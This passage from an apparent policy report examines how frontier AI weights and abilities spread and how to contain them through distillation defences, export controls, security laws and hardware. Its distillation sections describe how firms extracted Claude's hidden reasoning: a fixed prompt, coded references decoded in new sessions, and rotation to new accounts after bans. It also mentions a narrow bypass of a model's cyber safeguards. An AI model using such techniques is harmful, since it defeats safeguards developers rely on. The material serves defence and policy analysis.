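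The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a smuggling network, broken up by the US Justice Department, that moved at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The case shows that people will evade chip controls, but those controls did not apply to open models. Gomes also cites a survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that employees were using public AI tools their employers had forbidden. The survey did not cover government bans or compare use before and after a ban.

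A third piece of evidence is the growth of Hugging Face, which hosted more than two million public models by 2025, together with software that makes them easy to run at home. This growth happened while open models were freely available. If anything, it shows how much AI use is already hidden without any restriction, since no provider can observe a model running on a private computer. If these users lost their open models, some would move to online services, where their use would be easier to monitor.

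The argument does support a warning about banning models that people already have. Law-abiding users would give them up, and the remaining users would have more reason to hide. The warning applies much less to a decision not to publish a dangerous model, because nobody outside the developer has a copy to hide. People who wanted its abilities would have to steal the weights, train their own model or settle for a weaker one.

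Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users where somebody can audit them, though determined evaders would still avoid them. He would prefer to let weights circulate and build controls into the chips that run them. Governments that did this would be regulating inference as well as training.

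## Copying a model's abilities without its weights

Even if no developer's weights were ever stolen, leaked or published, other companies could still copy some of a model's abilities. They could train their own model on the original's answers, which is called distillation, or learn the methods the developer used to build it. Either route weakens rules that cover only training, but less than the spread of weights does, because the copier still has to train a model.

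### How distillation works

The model being copied is called the teacher, and the new model is the student. The student has usually been through pre-training already. The distiller then takes five steps:

1. Write or collect prompts in the area to be copied, such as programming.
2. Send them to the teacher, often through many accounts.
3. Save the answers and, where possible, the reasoning the teacher wrote before answering.
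4. Throw out wrong or badly formatted answers.
5. Train the student to predict the saved text one token at a time.

"Distillation" originally had a narrower meaning. In the version researchers described in 2015, the student learns the teacher's probability for every possible next token. If the teacher gives "doctor" 60%, "nurse" 30% and "surgeon" 10%, the student learns to give the same three figures. Training reduces the quantity

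−Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a newsletter article from February 2026, points out that this is impossible with models sold as an online service, because customers don't get the information it needs. A distiller who sees only that the teacher wrote "doctor" can reduce only −log q("doctor"). Each token then teaches the student less, so the distiller needs more text.

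A teacher model's reasoning is especially useful to distillers because it shows how the model reached its answer, which may be only a single number. Developers therefore hide or summarise the reasoning, and distillers look for ways around this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes several. Alibaba made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer by adding a fixed prompt to each request. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its raw reasoning, and Moonshot AI and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

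A teacher model can also help train a student by grading answers rather than writing training text. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) reported that DeepSeek had used Claude to do this. The grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program adjusts it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

### What a student learns

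Skill at reasoning transfers well from a teacher model to a student. In January 2025, DeepSeek trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 800,000 examples prepared with its own R1 model. The student solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, while R1 solved 79.8%. DeepSeek also gave a Qwen model of the same size a long course of reinforcement learning without a teacher, and that model solved only 47.0%.

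In its own experiments, Anthropic also found that distillation can bring large gains in coding, reasoning and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese campaigns collected. It found that distillation can help a model gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the exchanges contain little about either subject. The company gives no scores, so the size of the effect is unclear. If the finding is right, a teacher model that refuses every dangerous question can still pass on much of the skill needed to answer one.

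The teacher's safeguards do not transfer to the student model. Ordinary coding answers contain few refusals, so the developer of a student trained on them has to add safeguards separately.

Other gains are uneven. Interconnects, whose author helped build the open model Olmo 3, says distillation can massively improve a student model in an area where its developer has little training material of its own. But researchers have also seen many cases where a teacher's answers made the student worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

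Reinforcement learning sets a firmer limit on copying. The student has to learn from its own attempts at a task, and producing them takes most of the computing. The teacher can supply the tasks and grades, but not those attempts. A developer that wants to go beyond imitation therefore still needs a lot of hardware.

It is less clear whether a student model must always remain weaker than its teacher. In April 2026, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling American models. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that he said the companies could not reproduce the models' full abilities but could make similar models to sell more cheaply. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports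 that the copies "appear to match" American models.

Interconnects gives a counterexample to any fixed ceiling on distillation. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Opus, in good part because Anthropic had distilled it well from versions of Opus. However, Anthropic had full access to both models, which an outside distiller does not have.

### The American government's accusations

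In September 2026, the US government made its most detailed public accusation in a joint cybersecurity advisory on distillation from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of exchanges, from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They think the Chinese government probably knew.

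The companies allegedly got around American developers' regional restrictions through resellers known as "transfer stations". They also spread requests over several providers, switched automatically when one blocked them, and shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers.

The agencies support the accusations against DeepSeek and Moonshot AI mainly with lists of the models and skills each company targeted. They do not say how many accounts or requests they traced to either company. Without such details, outsiders have little to check, though intelligence agencies often have good reasons to withhold them.

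The agencies appear to be wrong in listing GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The original R1 came out in early 2025, before Grok 4 in July and GPT-5 in August, so it cannot have learned from either. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, such as V3.2 from December 2025, but they do not say so. The discrepancy doesn't refute the general accusation, which American developers support with their own evidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the list for how a particular model was trained.

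The agencies also say that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. But in its September account, Anthropic says Moonshot AI collected data mostly from the Opus models. The only attempt to collect data from Fable in Anthropic's case studies was by Z.ai, which gave up.

### What Anthropic detected

In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, it had found further campaigns by seven Chinese companies. The table shows the five for which it gives a count.

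| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were MiniMax and SenseTime. Anthropic says MiniMax set up a reselling service through a shell company, apparently to collect users' conversations with American models. SenseTime bought conversations from outside vendors, so a company may be able to distill a model without ever querying it.

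These counts are larger than the number of training examples the companies obtained. Moonshot AI and DeepSeek secretly passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as their own models' work. In ten days, Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 requests this way and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Over ten days in June, Z.ai used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

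Anthropic attributes all these campaigns to the companies with high confidence. In February, it said it had compared IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, and had traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers. Outsiders cannot see this evidence either. Anthropic competes with the accused companies and supports the export controls that restrict their supply of chips, so it has an interest in how people explain the companies' progress. It is also best placed to know who has been using Claude.

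The Z.ai case matters most for rules meant to contain dangerous abilities. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the model that later turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks, Z.ai tried to collect answers to hacking exercises from Claude Fable. Fable's cyber safeguards hindered this, so Z.ai collected answers from another American developer's best model. The three agencies separately say that by mid-2026 Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5, one of the models whose cyber skill had impressed British evaluators. Nobody has published a test of GLM-5.3 trained without the distilled data, so it is unclear how much of its skill came from the American model.

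### How much distillation explains

The three agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of how the Chinese companies develop models. The inference is weak because a company can gain little from a vast amount of text, while DeepSeek gained a great deal from a small, well-chosen set, R1's 800,000 examples.

Interconnects doubts that distillation is crucial to the later stages of these companies' training. It estimates that Moonshot AI and MiniMax obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. That would be a useful amount, since one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets had 20 billion tokens. But DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have had a negligible effect on its next model.

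That last judgement is out of date given the September figures. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks in July, more than five times the total Anthropic had reported in February. The point about reinforcement learning still holds, because Chinese companies have published strong research on it and could not have gained that skill just by collecting Claude's answers.

On the other side, an article in Just Security argues that China's apparent gains in efficiency did not come from engineering alone. This claim is much more modest than the agencies', and the evidence supports it. Distillation has probably saved these companies time and money, particularly in coding and agent work, while they did much of the rest themselves. Nobody outside the companies can say how much compute it saved.

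### Defences against distillation

Developers can try to identify and block distillers. Anthropic looks for repetitive prompts and coordinated accounts, bans the accounts it links to a campaign, and can ask suspicious users to prove their identity. Bans alone don't work for long. When Anthropic banned a group of nearly 5,000 accounts used by Alibaba, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second group.

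Another approach is to make the answers less useful for training. Claude now summarises its reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 new accounts on Anthropic's developer interface cannot edit the messages before the reasoning. Editing those messages is a common way to trick the model into revealing its reasoning. The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers. This could spoil a student model's training data, but a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it.

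In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had reduced distillers' data collection by around 90 to 99%. The Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that distillers now extract 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens. Anthropic puts the false-alarm rate below 0.1%, according to 杨's *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%* (2026).

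Even a 99% cut may leave a distiller with enough data to be useful. If the cut applied equally to exchanges, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would fall to about 1.5 million, still almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used in its R1 experiment. The comparison is rough because one good example is more useful than many poor ones. Anthropic can measure only the campaigns it detects, and a distiller can turn to a developer with weaker defences, as Z.ai did.

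Governments have less direct influence. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubts that the plan the US government announced in April will worry China's developers. According to Interconnects, fully preventing distillation is close to impossible while anyone can buy access to the best models.

The surest defence is therefore to restrict access. Anthropic had seen no distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the public. Interconnects expects no leading developer to stop selling access entirely, because too much of their business depends on those sales. A licensing authority could still require developers not to sell access to the few models with the most dangerous abilities.

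### Theft of research methods

Someone who learns how a developer trains its models may not need the models' answers to copy their abilities. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's earlier work on weights to algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design know-how that make AI systems cheaper or better. The compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halved about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, so a thief who gained two years of such improvements would need only about an eighth as much compute for the same performance.

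Insights are harder to guard than weights because they are small and exist in many places. A developer can keep its weights on a few servers and limit how fast data leaves them, but an important method may be in a researcher's code, a planning document, a chat message and the memories of 50 employees. A few lines of code or a short conversation may be enough to pass it on. Limiting outgoing data can delay the theft of weights for months, but it barely delays the theft of a page of notes.

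Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 attack vectors in nine categories. The experts they consulted rated spying through people and other methods that don't involve hacking as highly feasible, even for the weakest class of attacker. Some information also leaks without an attacker, when employees talk about their work at conferences and over dinner.

The main remedy is compartmentalisation, which means dividing knowledge so that few people or machines hold a complete insight. The five insight security levels (ISLs) apply it more and more strictly.

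| Level | What it involves |
|---|---|
| ISL1 and ISL2 | Basic security and ordinary business practice, with access for those who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal classification of information, insider-threat programmes, separated networks, checks on suppliers |
| ISL4 and ISL5 | Isolated and shielded facilities, government-standard vetting, limits on travel, remote work and communication |

Each level also requires suitable protection for the weights, because weights can reveal some of the methods behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not tell developers which level to choose. A company might protect its weights at SL4 but its insights only at ISL2 if it thought attackers were more likely to target the weights.

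They think developers can probably start on the first three levels now. The top two would change how a company works and might need government help. They would also reduce productivity more than the equivalent protection for weights, because researchers can hardly develop an idea without discussing it. This supports Brundage's advice to concentrate on weights, at least for a developer that lacks the resources to do both well.

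Stolen methods also last longer than distilled data in one respect. A developer can stop a rival from distilling its next model by cutting off access, but the rival can still use a stolen technique in every later training run.

### Why a training cap still applies

Someone who steals a model's weights skips training, so limits on training compute don't affect what the stolen model can do. Someone who distills the model or steals its training methods still has to train a model on a large number of chips. Inspectors can look for those chips, and a compute cap applies to the training run.

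Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train from scratch, copying cuts this tenfold, and an agreement bans training runs above 10^24 operations. The copier needs 10^25 operations, which is still ten times the limit. The table shows how the result changes with the difficulty of the ability.

| Operations without copying | With a tenfold saving | Under a cap of 10^24 |
|---|---|---|
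| 10^26 | 10^25 | Still banned |
| 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | Still banned |
| 10^25 | 10^24 | Just allowed |
| 3 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^23 | Allowed |
| Any amount, with stolen weights | None | No training run to ban |

For the copier, a tenfold saving in compute has the same effect as a cap ten times higher. A regulator could restore the original margin by lowering the cap to 10^23, but this would block more models that are harmless. If the compute required keeps halving every eight months, a tenfold saving also lets an ability fit under the cap about 27 months sooner.

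The cap is much weaker against a distiller who starts from somebody else's published model, because the pre-training is already done and only the fine-tuning counts. Scher and colleagues would limit fine-tuning to 10^23 operations. By the usual approximation, that is enough to train a model that uses 40 billion parameters per token on about 420 billion tokens, slightly more than Interconnects' highest estimate of what Moonshot AI and MiniMax had collected by February. Someone could therefore distill on a very large scale within the limit. How capable the resulting model would be depends on how good the published model was and how much reinforcement learning they could fit into the same 10^23 operations.

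The teacher's own computing mostly doesn't count towards the cap either. Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute, because the teacher's chips generate the training text. But the teacher's share is fairly small. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter used, so a teacher that uses 100 billion parameters per token would need about 8 × 10^22 operations to write 400 billion tokens. Adding those operations to the student's total, as a recital of the EU's AI Act does for synthetic data, would seldom push a run over a cap of 10^24.

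## Laws and hardware for keeping weights contained

A cap on training compute does not restrain anyone who already has a model's weights. Governments have tried to deal with this through export controls, which limit who may receive weights or use a model, and through laws that require developers to guard the weights. Engineers have also proposed hardware that would make weights hard to copy, even for the people who run the model.

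### The American export rule for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added model weights to its export control list for the first time. The new category, 4E091, covered the weights of the most advanced closed models, and a company would have needed a licence to send them abroad. According to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025), the threshold was 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and any other later training.

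A foreign company could have tried to avoid the rule by renting American chips, training a model on them and taking the weights home. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* therefore warned cloud providers that they might be aiding a violation if they helped a company from outside a list of approved countries train a covered model. Providers were supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the model.

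The category exempted published weights, because American export controls generally don't apply to published technology. It also exempted closed models that were less advanced than the best published one. National Law Review describes this comparison in terms of training compute, so the threshold would have risen whenever somebody published a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The table shows how this would have affected a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

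| Compute of the most advanced published model | Effective threshold | Licence needed for the closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 (Llama 3.1-405B) | 10^26 | Yes |
| 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Yes |
| 3 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | No |

The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes the same exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the most advanced open ones. The exemption measures power by training compute, and it would have grown much faster if it had used test scores instead. Kimi K2.5, for instance, matched Grok 4's score with far less training compute. Its release would have changed nothing under the compute measure, but could have exempted Grok 4's weights from control under a measure based on scores.

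It makes sense to exempt open models, because licensing a file that anyone can download achieves nothing. It also makes sense to exempt closed models that are weaker than the best open one, because a foreign buyer who cannot get them can use the open model instead. But together the exemptions meant that developers outside American jurisdiction could reduce the number of models the American rule covered by publishing a good enough open model.

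The rule had little time to have much effect. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, complaining that it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* ChinaTalk and Tech Policy Press describe the weight controls as unenforced rather than repealed, though the distinction makes little practical difference to exporters.

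### The order to cut off foreign users of Claude

The Trump administration returned to export controls a year later, this time to restrict the use of a model. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order that led it to switch off its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately, without consulting the public first, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

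The letter covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide within hours. Its other models stayed available.

The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the problem was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports the government's account, as given by David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. According to that account, a partner trusted by both sides, reportedly Amazon, had shown that it could get around Fable's safeguards. Sacks said the technique made a cyber weapon usable. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused.

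Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a narrow technique that essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which Anthropic said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that defeated them broadly. Anthropic argued that no developer could release a model if a narrow weakness were enough to have it recalled.

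Outsiders could not settle this because neither side published the full demonstration. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) thought the models' reported offensive skills gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence services. But the regulation BIS cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

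Commerce first eased the block on Mythos, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, reports that Commerce lifted them after reviewing the national security concerns. Access began to return on 1 July, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

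Competitors took advantage of the interruption. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) notes that Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as usable anywhere. Z.ai must have trained the model well before the order, so the order probably affected its marketing more than its decision to publish. But access controls like this can increase foreign demand for the open releases that undermine containment.

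### Whether using a hosted model is an export

When a person in Paris sends Claude a question, the answer crosses a border but the weights stay on the server. Whether Anthropic has exported anything depends on what the government is trying to control.

Export law applies most easily to the weights, because they are the technology itself and giving them to a foreigner would fit the ordinary meaning of an export. American law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A control on weights would therefore affect foreign employees who handle the files, but not ordinary users, who never receive them.

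The order's ban on foreign nationals did not cover citizens or lawful permanent residents, and many foreign-born engineers are one or the other. Graylin and Rosenwasser therefore overstate the effect when they say that such a ban shuts most engineers at American developers out of their own models. They base this on the fact that up to 70% of the technical staff at leading developers are foreign-born. The order could still exclude people a developer needs, including some who would fix the security problem.

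The government could instead try to control dangerous answers. Export rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. One objection, raised in the Harvard Law Review, is that the letter named the two models but no particular answers or controlled items. The answers also did not exist yet, and BIS has said that potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

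The broadest theory is that using the model is itself an export. But BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and a user of Fable sees no weights, architecture or source code. The government's best reply is that foreign companies can use the model's answers for distillation. However, the deemed-export rule does not cover compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it, so it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a model's answers a deemed export.

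Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. In January 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown treats the bill, which was still pending in June, as evidence that BIS does not already have this power. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted it.

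The law on hosted access matters less for containment than the argument suggests. Whatever its legal basis, an order of this kind works only while the developer controls access to the model. It would not have stopped a thief from using a stolen copy.

### Where export controls can still work

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control of weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a point where a few suppliers control something many people need. Published weights have no chokepoint, because anyone who downloads them can supply them to others.

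Chips and the machines that make them fit the description much better. An August essay in Just Security argues that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, although they can no longer determine which country leads in AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser are more pessimistic, noting that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. They also note that Chinese open models grew from less than 2% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61% of usage among its top models.

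Neither fact shows that the controls failed, because OpenRouter's figures reflect price and convenience as well as ability, and nobody knows how small the gap would have become if China could have bought every chip it wanted. But the figures show that chip controls have not kept capable weights from spreading. The controls limit how many copies of a model a country can run and how quickly it can train the next one.

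The other useful point of control is the developer, before it publishes the weights. An American rule could require a licence to publish the most dangerous weights, but it would have to drop the exemption for published material, which left 4E091 with nothing to cover. That would face a constitutional challenge, because the exemption partly reflects the First Amendment's protection of speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but would build First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme anyway. American law could not stop a Chinese company from publishing in China, so the scheme would also need Chinese rules, something like the export controls that Beijing has drafted.

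### Legal duties to protect weights

Export controls restrict who may receive a developer's weights, but they do not necessarily require the developer to guard those weights well. The withdrawn 2025 rule did set security conditions for storing the most advanced American weights abroad. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that deal with security directly.

The EU's AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models with systemic risk, which include those trained with more than 10^25 operations, and for the equipment that holds them. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 gives the details. Developers that sign it must state which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, non-state outsiders, and any others they expect. Developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

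California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a plan that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders or outsiders. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser, starts in 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Those with models above 10^26 operations and over $500 million in yearly revenue | Large developers of frontier models |
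| Main duty | Set a security goal and meet it | Publish a security plan and follow it | Publish a safety plan and follow it |
| Time to report incidents | 5 days for a serious breach, including theft of weights | Usually 15 days | 72 hours |
| Who enforces it | The European Commission's AI Office | The state attorney general | The state attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator |

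None of these laws requires a fixed level on RAND's scale. A Californian developer with a weak plan can comply by publishing and following it. The public can at least compare plans, and a developer that doesn't do what it promised risks a penalty.

Under California's reporting rule, theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A government that stole a model and used it quietly for research might never cause an injury traceable to the theft, so the developer might never have to report the theft. The European reporting duty is more useful here because it covers the theft itself. A regulator that learns of a theft within days can at least warn others and reconsider which training runs to allow.

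The European Code also has the same weakness as 4E091. Developers do not have to apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than one already available for download, so each strong open release reduces the number of closed models they must protect. The duty also ends when the developer publishes the weights. California's does too, because it covers only unreleased weights.

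The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS power over foreign users but would not require developers to improve the security of their weights. The US administration has also introduced a framework that *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes as de facto licensing of AI models. The administration had not released the text by mid-October, and Conner could not tell which models the framework covered. It might contain strict security conditions, but while the text is secret, outsiders cannot check whether anyone has met them.

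### Checking a developer's security

If a law requires good security, someone has to test that security. The European AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models, but a company's written description of its security shows only what the company intends to do. Gekker and colleagues find that many AI security standards exist, but regulators and companies still lack practical ways to check compliance with them.

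The best test is probably a simulated attack, known as red-teaming. Commercial firms can imitate criminals and some state hackers, but Gekker and colleagues say that none can fully imitate the best-resourced states, and they want governments to run some of these tests using what their intelligence agencies know about real attackers. The testers would sometimes start with an employee's password or access to a building, because a state might well obtain these. They would return later to check whether the company had fixed the problems.

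A stricter model is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor site. A few inspectors at each leading AI developer would cost little compared with a training run, and they would notice changes that a yearly audit misses. Anyone who wanted to steal the weights would also target the inspectors, so a government would have to vet them and limit what they could copy.

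### Keeping weights in monitored data centers

Better inspection still leaves weights on ordinary computers. Engineers have proposed three ways to change this. The table compares them.

| Proposal | What it mainly stops | What it assumes about the developer | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few monitored data centers | Copies leaving the site unnoticed | It admits inspectors before it has made any outside copies | Inspections could start now, but checks strong enough for rival states need years of work |
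| Model locking | Use of stolen files on other machines | It keeps no readable copy elsewhere and protects the keys | Parts are on sale, but few complete systems are in service |
| Secure weight module | Theft of weights by someone who controls the surrounding computers | It loads the weights safely and destroys other copies | A full device is several years away |

Confinement depends least on new technology. Scher and Thiergart, who favor it as a way to keep track of every running copy, think physical access can often make up for missing technical tools. If governments agreed, inspectors could enter data centers immediately, count the chips and install cameras to confirm that none leave. Cameras can't detect a file sent out over a network, so inspectors would also have to control the network connections and check what people carry out.

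Rival governments have a harder problem because each wants to check the other's data centers without revealing its own secrets. One proposal places a secure processor beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory or control which other chips it communicates with. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. They expected most of the other methods they examined to need years of research as well.

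If weights had to stay confined, a developer could not sell to customers who want to run a model on their own premises. A government might accept this restriction for a model that could help design a pathogen, but would find it hard to justify for an ordinary office assistant.

### Locking weights to approved chips

Developers could also encrypt the weights so that only approved chips can run them. Al Ramiah and colleagues list this idea, called model locking, among the hardware controls for their proposed pause on training. It builds on confidential computing. A typical system would work like this:

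1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted files to the data center.
2. A chip there uses a secret key in its hardware to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software. This proof is called attestation.
3. A separate server checks the proof and sends the chip the key to decrypt the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, runs the model and lets out only the answers.

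A thief who copies the files from a drive gets nothing usable, and neither does a cloud company's employee who fully controls the server but cannot read the protected memory. Someone with a stolen password can still use the model, but the developer can revoke that access.

Much of the hardware exists. AMD, Intel, Nvidia and Amazon all sell chips or cloud services with protected areas, and Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into regular use. The suppliers do not yet share a method of attestation, which makes it harder for an outsider to verify a system built from several companies' parts.

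The chip's secret key is an obvious target for thieves. Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted such a key could make a chip appear to be somewhere else. With model locking, a stolen chip key could also let an unapproved machine pass as an approved one and receive the decryption key.

Software is another weakness. According to Gekker and colleagues, even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights to an attacker. If a system has 40 components and each has a 0.5% chance of containing such a flaw, the chance that at least one does is about 18%.

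Model locking also protects the weights from outsiders much better than from their developer. Most current work covers inference, while training still produces readable weights and checkpoints on the developer's machines. A regulator that did not trust the developer would have to lock the weights from the start of training and hold a share of the key. In existing systems the hardware vendor usually manages the keys used for attestation, so an American chip company could decide which machines another country's models may run on.

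The technique may also spread copies more widely. Gekker and colleagues see an advantage in letting developers safely put closed models on customers' own servers or internet providers' equipment. This would help business but make the weights harder to contain. If a model were in 1,000 buildings and somebody found a flaw in the chips that protected it, the developer would have to fix the chips in every building before a thief reached any of them.

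### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues propose a more radical device for models that need RAND's highest security level, which is protection from the most capable states. A secure weight module (SWM) would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one sealed, tamper-resistant unit. It would take in text and return answers, and its hardware would have no command for reading the weights.

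The design removes most of the software that makes model locking fragile. An SWM would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy the weights. One part of its memory would hold the weights, and the hardware would allow that part to be written only once. The other part would hold the user's text, the intermediate results and the answer. Fixed connections would let the chip compute with the weights without ever moving them into the second part, and a separate monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. If someone tried to open the case, the module would erase its contents.

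Banks and internet companies already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices of this kind. But those devices contain fairly simple circuits, while an SWM would need the computing power of a full AI chip. A model as large as Kimi K3 fills a whole server, so engineers would have to seal the entire server or link several modules without creating a new way for the weights to leak.

Existing tamper-resistance standards were not written to address attacks by states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates from leading firms that hardware able to resist a state would take between 18 months and 4 years to develop. They aim to keep the performance loss below 10%, since developers are unlikely to buy hardware that makes their service much slower. The experts they consulted ranked the SWM eighth in importance among security priorities and confidential computing fourth.

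Even a perfect module would release answers, and a rival could distill the model by training on them. Gekker and colleagues therefore propose building defences against distillation into the module's interface. Cryptographers spent decades proving which operations a key-storage device can safely perform, but nobody has done the equivalent work for a language model. It is not yet known how many answers a module could give before a rival had learned too much.

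An SWM also protects only the weights inside it. Because its memory accepts weights only once and its chip can run the model but not train it, the developer has to train the model on other machines and then transfer the weights. A thief could bypass the module by taking a checkpoint from the training cluster. The developer would have to delete every other copy after loading the weights, but nobody can prove a deletion. An agreement between rival states would therefore have to combine the module with close monitoring of training.

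### Why publication defeats these protections

All three proposals protect weights by controlling the machines that hold them. Once a developer publishes its weights, anyone can download a readable copy and run it on ordinary chips. Inspecting the original data center, sealing the original module or encrypting the developer's copy does not restrict the copies held elsewhere.

A developer could publish an encrypted model file that only approved chips could open. People could download the model and run it on approved hardware in their own buildings, which would meet some of the demand for local use. However, they could not freely study or change the weights, and whoever controlled the keys could still refuse them access. The model would still be closed, so it would not satisfy most people who want open weights.

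The only way to block the use of a model after publication would be to change chips so that they could not run any model without approval. Governments would have to do this for nearly all capable hardware, including chips people already own. A training-only regime is designed not to regulate that hardware.

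## What the holder of escaped weights can do

Someone who obtains a frontier model's weights can run the model as it is, alter it, or use it to help build a stronger one. These uses need very different amounts of computing power, so rules that cover only training affect them differently.

| Use | What the holder needs | Can a training-only regime stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | Chips with enough memory for the weights | No |
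| Altering it | Those chips, some example text and a short training run | No, because the run is far too small |
| Building a stronger model | Research skill, chips for experiments and usually a large training run | It can stop the large run but not the research |

### How the number of chips sets the scale

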